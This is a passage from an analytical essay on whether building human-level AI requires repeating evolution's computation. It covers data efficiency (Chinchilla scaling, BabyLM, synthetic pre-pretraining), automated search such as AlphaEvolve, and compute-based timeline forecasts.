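D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the original exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, the saving is a factor of 8.5. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that Hoffmann's team had stopped the fitting procedure too early and rounded the constants enough to bias predictions. Their corrected exponents, about 0.35 and 0.37, reduce the saving to a factor of about 7. An infinitely large model would still need more than a tenth of the data. A model 20 times larger, the size of a brain, would need about a quarter.

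Patel concludes from this calculation that people are on a different scaling curve from current models. Increasing model size saves more data when the original model was trained on more data than the best split between size and data calls for. Developers often train small models this way because they cost less to run. The usual rule is 20 tokens per parameter, but the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on more than 200. With the corrected exponents, an infinitely large model would match it with about a thirtieth of the data. That saving is larger than the one Patel calculated, but the infinitely large model would still need several thousand times as much data as a person.

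All of these figures assume that the formula holds far beyond the range of models it was fitted to. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the formula's advice on how to split a budget between model size and data, but that is much easier to get right than the behaviour of an infinitely large network. The formula also adds the effects of size and data separately, whereas *Skaling* (2026) proposes a law in which they interact. In one comparison, both laws were fitted to a limited set of training runs and used to predict distant ones, and the new law's error was about a sixth of the Chinchilla law's. With a full set of runs, the two did about equally well. If size and data do interact, the limit for infinite size could be different.

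The constants also describe transformers that learn in the standard way, and a brain is not a transformer. A more basic problem is that the calculation holds the loss fixed. Gwern notes that even small, old models such as GPT-2 seem to predict the next token better than people do, although people are far better at using what they read. People are efficient in the sense that they gain abilities from text without ever reaching a low loss. The Chinchilla calculation is therefore good evidence that size alone won't let models predict text well from a lifetime's worth of words, but weaker evidence about how many words a very large model would need to become capable.

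### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest, gives language models about as many words as a child gets and measures what they learn. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a round with 32 models. Entrants could use 100 million words or, in a smaller division, 10 million. The standard collection includes speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles and the Simple English version of Wikipedia. A model could go through its text only about ten times, because the organisers considered dozens of repetitions unlike anything in childhood.

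Several of the tests compare the probabilities a model gives to two sentences. In BLiMP, a grammar test, a model passes an item if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, such as "the dogs bark" over "the dogs barks". EWoK uses similar comparisons to test everyday knowledge about the physical and social world. In GLUE, a group of tests, a model gets some extra training on each task, then answers questions about a passage or judges whether one sentence follows from another.

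| Model | Language score, 10 million words | Language score, 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, ordinary next-token prediction | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| Best new entry | 58.3 | 58.4 |
| Best version of GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner | 57.3 | 63.0 |

The best entry trained on 10 million words beat the ordinary GPT-2 design trained on 100 million, so a better method more than made up for having a tenth of the data. That entry learned by filling in hidden words, and the choice of which words to hide kept changing to concentrate on the ones that were hardest to predict. With 100 million words, no new entry beat GPT-BERT, which combines next-token prediction with filling in hidden words. Many teams arranged the text from easy to hard, but this again helped less than changing the network or the training objective.

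The models did best at grammar. Some trained on 100 million words matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP. Wilcox (2025) also concludes from the first BabyLM round that a model can learn robust rules of language from a human quantity of text, though not yet in a way that resembles human learning. A network designed by people can apparently learn grammar from no more words than a child needs, and without much of whatever evolution contributes, at least when the task is to recognise which sentences are correct.

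The BabyLMs did much worse at using language. All stayed below human scores on GLUE. On EWoK, where guessing gives 50%, they generally scored below 60%. Charpentier and colleagues also describe work by Askari and colleagues in which models trained on 100 million words fell well short of children on the unwritten rules of conversation, such as staying relevant. This is evidence against the idea that models need more text only because they learn more subjects, since BabyLMs lack things that every 12-year-old knows.

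The organisers also hoped to replace some of the extra training with examples in the prompt, but they had to give up the idea because reliable in-context learning didn't appear with so little data. They cite evidence that induction heads, the simplest known mechanism for it, form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is 12 to 25 times what a person takes in by adulthood, and the model has only then begun to learn from its prompt. Much of the extra data may therefore go into making the model able to learn at all, which evolution is supposed to have already done for people.

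A new division in 2025 tested whether interaction would help by letting a larger model mark or correct what the small one wrote, as a parent might. The best entry, which marked its model's stories for coherence, readability and creativity, scored 54.4 on the language tests, lower than a GPT-2 model trained in the ordinary way. This is some evidence that feedback alone doesn't explain children's efficiency, although a parent who shares a child's surroundings, activities and goals gives much richer feedback than a mark for a story.

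*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a fourth round of the BabyLM contest, which adds Dutch and Chinese. The contest does not require entrants to simulate a child, as one entrant's report, *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), points out.

### Limited text and unlimited computation

A brain does far more computation per token than a model does in training. Using Cotra's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 3 × 10^15 FLOP for each token a person takes in by age 18. Training Llama 3 took about 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, about 7,000 times less. Most of what a brain does has nothing to do with language, but the comparison suggests that models might need less data if developers used more computation on each token.

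Until recently, developers had little reason to make models learn more from less text, because new text was easy to find. It is now getting scarcer. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that each year the amount of text on the web grows by 3% while the computation spent on pretraining quadruples. They asked how well a model could do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. They used 200 million tokens of web text, which happens to match Patel's figure for a person.

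Training on the same text repeatedly helped at first, but eventually the models memorised it and got worse at predicting new text. Larger models had the same problem, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Kim and colleagues fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which discourages memorising by constantly pulling every parameter towards zero. The best setting was about 30 times the usual one. With it, larger models always did better, up to the largest they tried.

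Kim and colleagues did better still with ensembles, groups of models that train separately and average their predictions. Three 300-million-parameter models together beat their estimate for a single infinitely large one. One theory is that each network tends to learn only one of several clues in the data, and separately trained networks learn different ones. When they trained one 300-million-parameter model partly on text that an ensemble of eight such models had generated, it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

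Other teams have reported larger savings. qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) claims that an ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total, trained on 100 million tokens, matched an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens. Kim and colleagues trained eight copies of an already pretrained Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Together, the copies scored slightly higher on mathematics tests than a model trained the standard way on all 73 billion tokens. Some of that saving came simply from using smaller batches of examples, so the standard method was probably a weak baseline.

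| Change | Factor by which it reduces the data needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model as large as a brain | about 4 | Chinchilla law |
| Infinitely large model | 7 to 8.5 | Chinchilla law |
| One 1.4-billion-parameter model with strong weight decay | 2.1 | measured by Kim and colleagues |
| Five such models | 3.75 | measured by Kim and colleagues |
| Unlimited number of unlimited models | 5.2 | extrapolated by Kim and colleagues |
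| Ensemble with 18 billion parameters | 10 | reported by qlabs.sh |
| Eight models, extra training in mathematics | 17.5 | measured by Kim and colleagues |

These factors overlap and have different baselines, so they shouldn't be multiplied together. Closing a gap of 10^5 would take about seven separate improvements as large as Kim and colleagues' factor of 5.2.

Their results also support Patel's claim about curves. They repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found that the loss fell at nearly the same rate with more data, whichever method they used. The better methods therefore gave about the same advantage at every size. We would expect this if people have something that these methods lack. But the researchers tested only four data set sizes, and they warn that the fits are noisy.

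### A better learning rule, or a stranger way to train

If neither size nor sensory data explains the gap, brains may have a better learning algorithm. Gwern thinks this used to be plausible but has become less so. Neuroscientists have proposed many learning rules that real neurons could follow, and in his judgement none does better than the standard method for training neural networks. Human brains also look like enlarged primate brains, without the major new features we might expect if they had a special algorithm. The comparison with primates is weak evidence, though, since apes could have the algorithm too. And the failure to find a better rule in seventy-odd years shows only that it isn't easy to find.

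He suggests instead that brains combine familiar ingredients in an unusual way. On his "catapult" hypothesis, a brain is vastly larger than its data require, takes very large steps as it learns, and sees a small but varied set of examples. The large steps keep it from settling into a solution that only memorises the examples. The brain performs badly for a long time, then is catapulted into a solution that works in new situations. This would explain why children take so long to become competent and why people remember so little of what they read.

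Gwern rates the idea "unlikely", and it remains untested. He proposes testing it by training models with trillions of parameters for relatively few steps, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) that repeatedly rises very high, then checking whether they make fewer of the strange errors that networks are prone to.

Kim and colleagues' experiments are the closest test of the hypothesis so far, and the results are mixed. Very large models with strong restraints on memorising did learn more from the same text, as the hypothesis predicts. But the improvement was smooth, with no sudden leap, and the best learning rate fell from 0.003 to 0.001 as the models grew. The largest model had 7 parameters per token of text, while a brain has about 500,000 synapses per token, so the experiments were far from the conditions Gwern has in mind.

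### One training run, billions of sessions

Patel explains why needing so much data matters little for a model, even though a person who had to read every public program on the internet before writing one would never find work. A person can do only one job at a time, and their knowledge is lost when they die, but a company can copy a trained model as often as it likes and spread the cost of training over billions of sessions.

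The extra computation that language models use is also small compared with evolution's. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computation as Cotra's estimate for a human lifetime, while evolution took 10^17 times that estimate. A method can therefore need a million times more words than a child and still use far less computation than the search that produced the child's brain.

Developers also pay people to produce training data. Patel describes job advertisements from Mercor and Surge, which recruit people for this work. The companies look for specialists who can turn old files into polished Word documents, lawyers who can write realistic securities filings, and consultants who can write sample market research. According to Patel, each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. He says the industry earns billions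 of dollars a year and will soon earn tens of billions, though he doesn't break these figures down.

Patel takes this spending as evidence that data drives progress more than better algorithms do. He adds that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, according to Epoch. He argues that a rival can copy a model's skills by training on its answers, but that the tricks behind its training are harder to copy. This gives his view some support, but the tricks spread too, because researchers publish many of them or take them to new jobs.

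Whether paying experts to teach a model a skill is worthwhile depends on how often people will use it. Suppose 500 experts spend a year teaching a model to draft a common kind of contract, at $200,000 each. The training costs $100 million, or ten cents a session if customers use the skill a billion times. If the skill is instead one insurer's own way of settling claims and is used 50,000 times, the same training costs $2,000 a session, which is much more than a new employee would cost.

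In practice the insurer would put its manual into the prompt, and for many jobs that is enough. It isn't enough when the manual leaves out important knowledge that workers pick up over months on the job. Patel thinks even software engineering requires a good deal of this knowledge. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now, partly because AI will make their work more valuable.

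For common skills, then, the data gap does little to weaken the claim that text can replace evolution's search. It weakens the claim much more for work that depends on learning quickly on the job, because developers have mostly used more examples in place of fast learning, and a new occupation has few examples. If a model needs the work of several hundred experts to learn the occupation, several hundred people have to become experts first.

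## Other ways to shorten evolution's search

Besides learning from human text, researchers could avoid evolution's computation by working out a better learning algorithm themselves, training networks on artificial data before training them on text, or using language models to search for improvements. All of these still draw on evolution's results, because the researchers have evolved brains and the language models are trained on what people wrote.

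### Designing the learner by hand

Byrnes thinks people will work out the learning algorithm for human-level AI and write it as code. He doesn't expect a replay of evolution or training on text to produce it. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he defines the view he rejects by three conditions: an outer algorithm searches for an inner one; the search does most of the design, so the programmers don't understand what it finds; and the inner algorithm is intelligent by itself, just as a person can answer a hard question without waiting for descendants to evolve.

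Byrnes accepts that AI might meet any two of these conditions, but doubts it will meet all three. For example, an automated search might choose the number of layers in a network that people designed and understand. He prefers to compare the genome to the source code of a machine learning program. Running the code then corresponds to growing up, the trained model to an adult's way of thinking, and the engineers to natural selection.

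His main argument is that automated search works best for algorithms that take little computation to run and are too complicated to write by hand. An image classifier is a good candidate because it runs in a fraction of a second and has to recognise trucks of every shape and colour. Learning algorithms are poor candidates because a single test can take weeks on a supercomputer, and the ones people use rest on a few simple principles, such as that things seen before will probably turn up again.

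The lifetime anchor puts the computation of a human childhood at about 10^24 FLOP. If a candidate must go through a childhood of that size before anyone can tell how well it learns, the computation used to train Grok 4 is enough to test 500 candidates, and evolution's total is enough to test 10^17. But a researcher who understands why one candidate failed can rule out many others without running them.

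Byrnes adds that people invented every well-known learning algorithm. He wrote this soon after the release of GPT-3 in 2020, and the argument has weakened since. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a learning rule that an automated search found from the experience of many agents. The rule beat the best hand-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games and also worked well on games that weren't used in the search. People still designed the network that represents the rule and the procedure that adjusted it, so the search began much closer to its goal than evolution did.

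He argues that evolution could have taken so long even if the algorithm is simple, because a good learner also needs suitable rewards, enough neurons and a culture to learn from. Sharing ideas and listening to them are each of little use without the other, so early humans had little reason to start doing either. AI developers already have a culture full of ideas, so the algorithm may be much easier to find than the time evolution took would suggest.

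### Training on one graphics card

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes proposes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. His evidence is the human brain, whose design has to fit in the genome and has changed little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. With that design, people learned to farm, do science and build rockets, none of which our ancestors did on the savannah. He guesses that about one consumer gaming graphics card would be enough to train human-level AI from scratch and run it at human speed.

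He also estimates that the training would take a thousandth of the computation that language models used in 2022. If we take GPT-4 as the reference, that is 2 × 10^22 FLOP. A top gaming card performs roughly 10^14 low-precision operations per second, the kind neural networks use, so the training would take one card about six years at full speed. The total is a fiftieth of Cotra's lifetime figure, a difference well within the uncertainty about how much a brain computes.

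Byrnes doesn't defend the estimate in that essay and says it rests on his opinions about what the brain is computing. The LessWrong reply to Byrnes argues against the estimate on the basis of sample efficiency. It surveys methods that learn from less data and finds that most of them use more computation to do so.

One example is EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program that learns a model of each game, searches through imagined moves before acting, and keeps re-analysing old experience with its latest model. After about two hours of play per game, its median score across 26 Atari games was 1.29, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the human benchmark is 1. It still scored below the human benchmark in 11 of the games. In Private Eye, where rewards are rare, it scored 100 points, compared with a human benchmark of about 70,000.

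Another example is synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which finds pairs of related documents, trains a model to write one from the other, and adds the model's output to the training text. This produced up to about 60% of the improvement expected from 20 times as much unique text, but matching documents, training the model and generating the new text take extra computation. According to the reply, the computation needed to train human-level AI is unlikely to come within a factor of 1,000 of what the best consumer graphics card can do.

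In the comments, Byrnes answered that sample efficiency is not his main reason for the low estimate. He also thinks imagined practice explains little about people. A program can simulate millions of games between two real ones, but a person replaying a memory takes in little new information, so replay takes time away from new experience.

The reply gives good reasons to expect that known methods will need more than a gaming card, but it can't rule out an unknown method, which is what Byrnes is proposing. The disagreement matters less for the comparison with evolution. A thousand times Byrnes's figure is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the amount used to train GPT-4, and a million times his figure would still be less than a trillionth of the evolution anchor. If people find such an algorithm, running it should be affordable on either view.

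The argument's weak point is how hard a simple algorithm may be to find. Byrnes himself says that decades of work and billions of dollars have not been enough. He compares the problem to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that could have a short proof even though mathematicians have long failed to find one. This is a fair reply to the objection that a simple algorithm would already be known, but it doesn't help us estimate how much longer the search will take.

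Human research uses little computation by evolution's standards. At Cotra's rate for a brain, 100,000 researchers thinking nonstop for ten years would perform about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. They can use so little because natural selection has already built their brains. Nobody knows, though, whether ten years or even a hundred would be enough.

### Learning from artificial data before text

A developer who doesn't know the right algorithm may still be able to give a network a better prior. In pre-pretraining, before the network trains on text, it learns to predict sequences that a simple program generates. This is meant to teach it habits such as looking back for a pattern, using unlimited data that takes almost no compute to generate.

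Random data can teach a network something about the world if the data is the output of random programs. Bloem (2025) explains why in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, using the example of two monkeys. One at a typewriter must hit every key correctly to produce Shakespeare, while one at a computer only has to type a program that produces Shakespeare. Suppose a 200-bit program prints a pattern a million bits long. Typing random bits produces the pattern with probability 2^−1,000,000, while running random bits as a program produces it with probability at least 2^−200. The output of random programs is therefore full of regularities, and a network must learn to find them to predict it.

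The theory also indicates what such training can't supply. Suppose the generator picks program c with probability p(c), and c produces the sequence x with probability p(x | c). The overall probability of x is

m(x) = Σ p(c) p(x | c) ≥ p(c) p(x | c)

and taking logarithms gives

−log₂ m(x) ≤ −log₂ p(x | c) − log₂ p(c)

The left side is the number of bits an ideal predictor of the mixture needs to encode x. This is at most −log₂ p(c) bits more than a predictor that knew the program from the start would need, however long the sequence. If the program had probability 2^−50, the difference is at most 50 bits. But the "program" behind human writing includes people and the world they describe, so the bound is very loose for text. A network can learn from random programs to look for repetition, but it can't learn facts about the world from them, such as that ice melts.

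Bloem passed random numbers through randomly weighted neural networks and trained transformers on the outputs. Without further training, these models predicted six simple datasets better than chance, and larger models did better. He describes the method as a way to use computation instead of data.

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used a more structured source. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change in steps by the same rule, which depends only on a cell's immediate neighbours. Their grids were 12 by 12, each cell had ten possible states, and a small random neural network supplied the rule. Every sequence had a new rule, so the model could predict the next grid well only by working out the rule from the earlier grids. The researchers discarded sequences that a standard compression program could shrink by half or more,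 because these were too predictable.

They trained models first on 164 million tokens of this data and then on ordinary text, mathematics or code. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, was 4–6% lower in most comparisons, and the models reached the final level of models trained without this data 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. For a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained on web text, perplexity fell from 14.66 to 13.82. Starting with the automata data even beat starting with 1.6 billion tokens of text. The effect on reasoning was smaller. The share of GSM8K school arithmetic problems solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

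Most of the benefit was in the attention layers, the parts of a transformer that look back at earlier tokens. Lee and colleagues found 22 times as many heads that match repeated patterns in networks trained on artificial data as in untrained ones. This matching is one component of an induction head. Models that learn only from text seem to need billions of tokens to form induction heads, so artificial data may be a quick way to give a model the beginnings of in-context learning.

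### A gain that depended on the starting numbers

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, repeated one of these experiments with a 400-million-parameter model. Perplexity fell by 5.4%, less than the 8.6% that Lee and colleagues had reported for their best model of that size. The original setup drew the random starting numbers that represent each token from a distribution with a standard deviation of 1. When Stern and colleagues reduced this to 0.02, a common default, the ordinary model improved by 9.0% and the difference between it and the model that had started with automata disappeared.

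Lee and colleagues had tested two ways of setting the starting weights, both different from the simple change that Stern and colleagues made, and neither recovered much of the gain. Stern and colleagues did not retune the amount of automaton data after making that change, so their reproduction shows that the ordinary model was poorly set up, but not the best that automata could do with the better setup.

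They then compared the methods with equal computation. Models that spent 1–10% of it on artificial data and the rest on text never predicted text significantly better than models that spent it all on text. This was true even when the model had only 100 million tokens of text and had to reread them many times, and also for an 881-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens.

Equal budgets are a stricter test, but they can't explain the conflict. In the repeated experiment, the automata added less than 2% to the roughly 9 billion tokens of text, and that little extra training would not normally lower perplexity by 5%. The starting numbers explain far more of the disagreement.

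*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result with larger models. The study mainly used sequences of interleaved brackets, in which every opening bracket must eventually be closed, and measured average scores on ten benchmarks. The table compares the three studies.

| | Lee and colleagues | Yamaguchi and colleagues | Stern and colleagues |
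|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model (parameters) | 3 billion | 7 billion | 881 million |
| Most text (tokens) | 98 billion | 100 billion | 50 billion |
| Main measure | perplexity | benchmark scores | prediction of text |
| Retuned the ordinary model's starting numbers | no | no | yes |
| Result | 4–6% lower perplexity in most tests | about 1 point higher on average | no gain for equal computation |

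In one comparison by Yamaguchi and colleagues, a 3-billion-parameter model trained first on brackets scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens of text, while a model trained without them scored 62.0 after 84 billion. Training on brackets took about 1% of the computation. An equally long warm-up on text gave almost no benefit, so the extra training steps don't explain the improvement.

Yamaguchi and colleagues found that nested brackets did not consistently improve scores on BLiMP, a grammar test, although earlier researchers thought that brackets taught grammar. The models did get better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in the text. Automata have no grammar but helped about as much as brackets. A task that only required models to remove duplicate tokens lowered the average score by 7.2 points. Brackets and automata both require a model to find a particular earlier position, while removing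 duplicates does not.

These benchmark gains may be real, but nobody has checked whether they remain when models of that size begin with better starting numbers. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), which covers several human languages, concludes in its subtitle that the method "Doesn't Always Help". Stern and colleagues also found that models quickly lost the ability to predict automata and brackets once training switched to text. Mixing 5% artificial data into every batch prevented this but did not reliably improve the predictions of text.

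After the retuning, both automata and brackets still helped in one case, when the artificial data was added on top of the text budget and the model had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text. By a billion tokens, the benefit was gone. Artificial data can therefore supply some of the prior that a learner needs when it has about as much language as a child, but a model with more text learns the same patterns from the text itself.

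Even taken at face value, the improvement is small compared with what evolution supplied. Closing the 10^5-fold data gap between models and people would take about 25 separate gains of 1.6 times each. People also chose the program that generates the automata. A better program might give models a much better prior, but someone would have to find that program first.

### Language models as a source of mutations

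In 2019 the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed automating that kind of search. His paper *AI-GAs* (AI-generating algorithms) argues that researchers who invent the parts of intelligence one by one may never find them all or learn how to combine them. He suggested that algorithms search instead for network designs, learning rules, and environments that provide the right lessons. He didn't think this would require as much computation as evolution used, because people can choose a better starting point and a more efficient search.

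Most random changes to a program break it. Fatal mutations were a similar problem in natural selection, but enormous populations made up for the losses. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Gordon et al., 2022) replaced random changes with a language model's suggestions. The model was trained on changes that programmers had made to real code, along with their descriptions of those changes, so it tended to propose changes that a person might make.

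The method was tested on simulated robots made of masses and springs, each described by a short Python program. The model altered existing programs, a simulator measured how far each robot travelled, and the search kept the best robot for each combination of height, width and mass. It kept many kinds of robot because a poor design may lead to a good one later. From a few simple starting designs, the process produced hundreds of thousands of working programs for a task that was not in the original model's training data. As in reinforcement learning, the model only had to make good attempts common enough for the tests to find them.

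### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea with much stronger models. One of its tasks was to find a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices (grids of numbers) with as few multiplications as possible. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for four-by-four matrices.

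The researchers began with an ordinary program that searches for multiplication methods by gradient descent. They marked the parts that AlphaEvolve could rewrite and supplied a second program to score the results. A cycle then has three steps:

1. **Propose.** AlphaEvolve selects some earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt with their scores. A language model suggests specific edits, for example to the way the program sets its starting values. A fast model makes most of the suggestions and a stronger one contributes occasionally.
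2. **Test.** A computer runs the edited program several times and records the fewest multiplications it achieved. Programs that fail an easy test don't go on to a harder one.
3. **Select.** The new program and its score go into the database, which favours high scores but also keeps varied approaches. The next prompt draws on the enlarged database.

AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement on Strassen's 49 in that setting for 56 years. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. These results depended on both the model's knowledge and the evolutionary search. They got worse without the evolutionary part, when the model received the same starting program each time.

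AlphaEvolve also improved the systems that train AI. It sped up a common calculation by 23% on average by finding a better way to divide it up, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. It also found a better scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. These savings are valuable to a company as large as Google, but they speed up the same learning process without reducing the amount of data it needs.

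Later systems have moved closer to improving AI itself. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues, including Clune, had a coding agent rewrite its own tools and instructions. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, rose from 20% to 50%, although its language model stayed the same. In 2026 Karpathy released AutoResearch, in which agents run experiments on training a small language model with a single GPU. Stern and colleagues used a similar loop to prepare their study of artificial data. A language model read the results of earlier trials and proposed the next settings, and needed fewer trials than a standard statistical method.

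All these systems depend on a test that a computer can run many times. Counting multiplications is easy, but it is hard to measure whether a new learning algorithm would lead to human-level AI, and small experiments can mislead. A search that rewarded low perplexity in Lee and colleagues' original setup would have selected the automata as a 5% improvement, even though changing one starting value lowered perplexity more. An automated researcher that doesn't detect such unfair comparisons will collect many improvements of this kind.

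### Automating AI research

OpenAI and Anthropic hope that models will take over more of the research as well as the testing. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-specified research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the work and set priorities. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours.

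The same month, Anthropic estimated in a post on the pace of AI development that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimates rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models. They don't measure how good the resulting ideas are, so even a large share needn't mean that Claude is close to finding a better learning algorithm.

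Kirgis and colleagues ran a small independent check in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions from two unpublished papers and compared the results with the human work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two cases are limited evidence, and both companies have since released stronger models. Still, the study suggests that agents can carry out experiments before they can reliably judge which experiments are worth doing and what the results mean.

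That judgement may be hard to learn from papers, which rarely mention the experiments that researchers considered and dropped. A model trained on papers will also tend to propose ideas that resemble published ones, which is a problem if the missing algorithm is unlike anything in the literature. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects language models to help find a new approach only in the way that programming libraries and search engines already do.

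The search for a better learner doesn't need to match evolution's scale to succeed. Testing a thousand candidates with as much computation as Grok 4 would take 5 × 10^29 FLOP, a two-hundred-billionth of the evolution anchor. If tests using a millionth of Grok 4's computation could show which candidates were promising, the computation used for Grok 4 would be enough to test a million of them. The computation needed to find a better learner may therefore depend as much on whether small tests predict results at full scale as on how good the proposed candidates are.

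## What each answer implies for forecasts of human-level AI

Anyone who thinks AI must repeat all of evolution's search can estimate when a single training run will be large enough. Grok 4's training in 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and evolution's 10^41 is 2 × 10^14 times as much. If the largest run grows by a factor g each year, the wait in years is

log(2 × 10^14) / log g

With fivefold growth this is about 20 years, which gives a date around 2045.

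Forecasters usually count better methods as well as more chips. If a new method gets the same result from a third of the computation, a developer's effective computation triples without any new hardware. Astral Codex Ten cites figures from Epoch in which effective computation grows 10.7-fold a year, because each year developers have 3.6 times as much real computation and use it 3 times as efficiently. At that rate, the wait is about 14 years, until 2039.

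| Computation needed | FLOP | Years at 5 times a year | Years at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value for the lifetime hypothesis in Cotra's forecast | 10^28 | 2 | 1 |
| Evolution's total, reduced by 10 orders of magnitude | 10^31 | 6 | 4 |
| Evolution's total, reduced by 5 orders of magnitude | 10^36 | 13 | 9 |
| Evolution's total in full | 10^41 | 20 | 14 |

The first row uses the median that Cotra's forecast starts from in 2020, which is ten times the 10^27 FLOP she gives elsewhere in her report. Each tenfold saving in computation from text or a cleverer search brings the date forward by about 17 months at the first growth rate and a year at the second. If growth continued at these rates, even the largest disagreement about evolution would move the date by only about 20 years.

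The last column is the less reliable one. Efficiency has tripled each year for ordinary training, but an artificial evolution might not improve as quickly. In the two middle rows, it also counts some of the savings twice, because those rows already assume savings from a better search.

Cotra limited these savings in her forecast. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that better methods would halve the requirement every two years but could never reduce it by more than five orders of magnitude, from 10^41 FLOP in 2020 to 10^36 by 2100. At that rate, the requirement would reach the limit by about 2053. Without a limit, it would fall to about 10^29 by 2100, below her estimate for training ordinary networks on tasks of medium length, and the evolution anchor would no longer serve as a high estimate. She allowed only two orders of magnitude for the lifetime anchor, where there is less waste to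 remove. If her limit of five orders of magnitude is counted from Grok 4, Epoch's growth rates give 2042 instead of 2039.

### What would stop the trend

Training runs would outgrow the energy supply long before 2045. A current AI chip performs roughly 10^12 FLOP per joule, so 10^41 FLOP would take 10^29 joules, as much energy as Earth absorbs from the Sun over 25,000 years. On the faster trend, the run in 2039 would need only about 3 × 10^34 real FLOP because better methods would reduce the computation required. On today's chips, even that would use 50 times as much energy as humanity now uses in a year.

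Chips are another limit. In July 2026 the podcaster Rob Wiblin reported, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, that the world's supply of AI computation was tripling every year. A training run that starts with 1% of that supply and grows fivefold a year would need all of it after nine years. Wiblin also reported that the number of machines that print advanced chips was growing by only 20% a year, and that the rental price of a 2022 Nvidia chip had risen 50% since December.

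Spending has grown quickly too, but it can't keep growing faster than the economy. Abram Demski, in his exchange with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, expects the growth in computing clusters to slow after 2028 and doesn't think it can continue past 2030 "without something quite extreme happening". A slowdown would have little effect on a forecast that human-level AI will take 10^28 FLOP, because a training run of that size is only a year or two away on either trend. A forecast of 10^36 FLOP or more depends on new hardware or a much better method, and neither can be predicted from past training runs.

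### What became of Cotra's forecast

Cotra gave most of the weight to anchors far below evolution's total, so her forecast was earlier. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), her report estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. By 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040.

In his 2026 retrospective, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that Cotra's approach held up well but that one input made its forecast date badly wrong. He draws on John Crox's 2025 assessment of a later version of the model by Tom Davidson. Cotra and Davidson both expected effective computation to grow about 3.6-fold a year. They were close on spending and chip prices, but they expected methods to become only 30% more efficient each year, whereas the rate in Epoch's data is 200%. Over six years, that difference alone amounts to a factor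 of about 150 in effective computation.

Cotra had based her estimate mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 network halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI because the task would be broader and less well defined. This adjustment was in the wrong direction. Alexander attributes the error to researchers having already made the easy improvements to image classifiers, while the methods for training the largest models could still be improved a lot. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other. With Epoch's numbers, Davidson's model gives 2030.

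Alexander also defends the anchors. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, so the average is close to the anchor he finds most plausible, a human brain that must learn tasks lasting hours to days. Removing all the other anchors barely changes the result. He isn't sure whether this shows that the method works or that Cotra was lucky.

Critics of this defence replied that averaging only helps when each estimate measures the right thing with some noise. If five factors are each wrong by about a factor of two in random directions, their product is typically wrong by a factor of about five, which is good for a rough guess. But if the number of nematodes alive in the Cambrian has no bearing on how hard it is to build a mind, an anchor based on it adds nothing and is a reason to doubt the judgement behind the other anchors. This criticism seems too harsh on the evolution anchor, which Cotra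 used mainly as a high estimate, but it is a fair objection to treating the cancellation as evidence, since two extreme anchors can cancel without either being informative.

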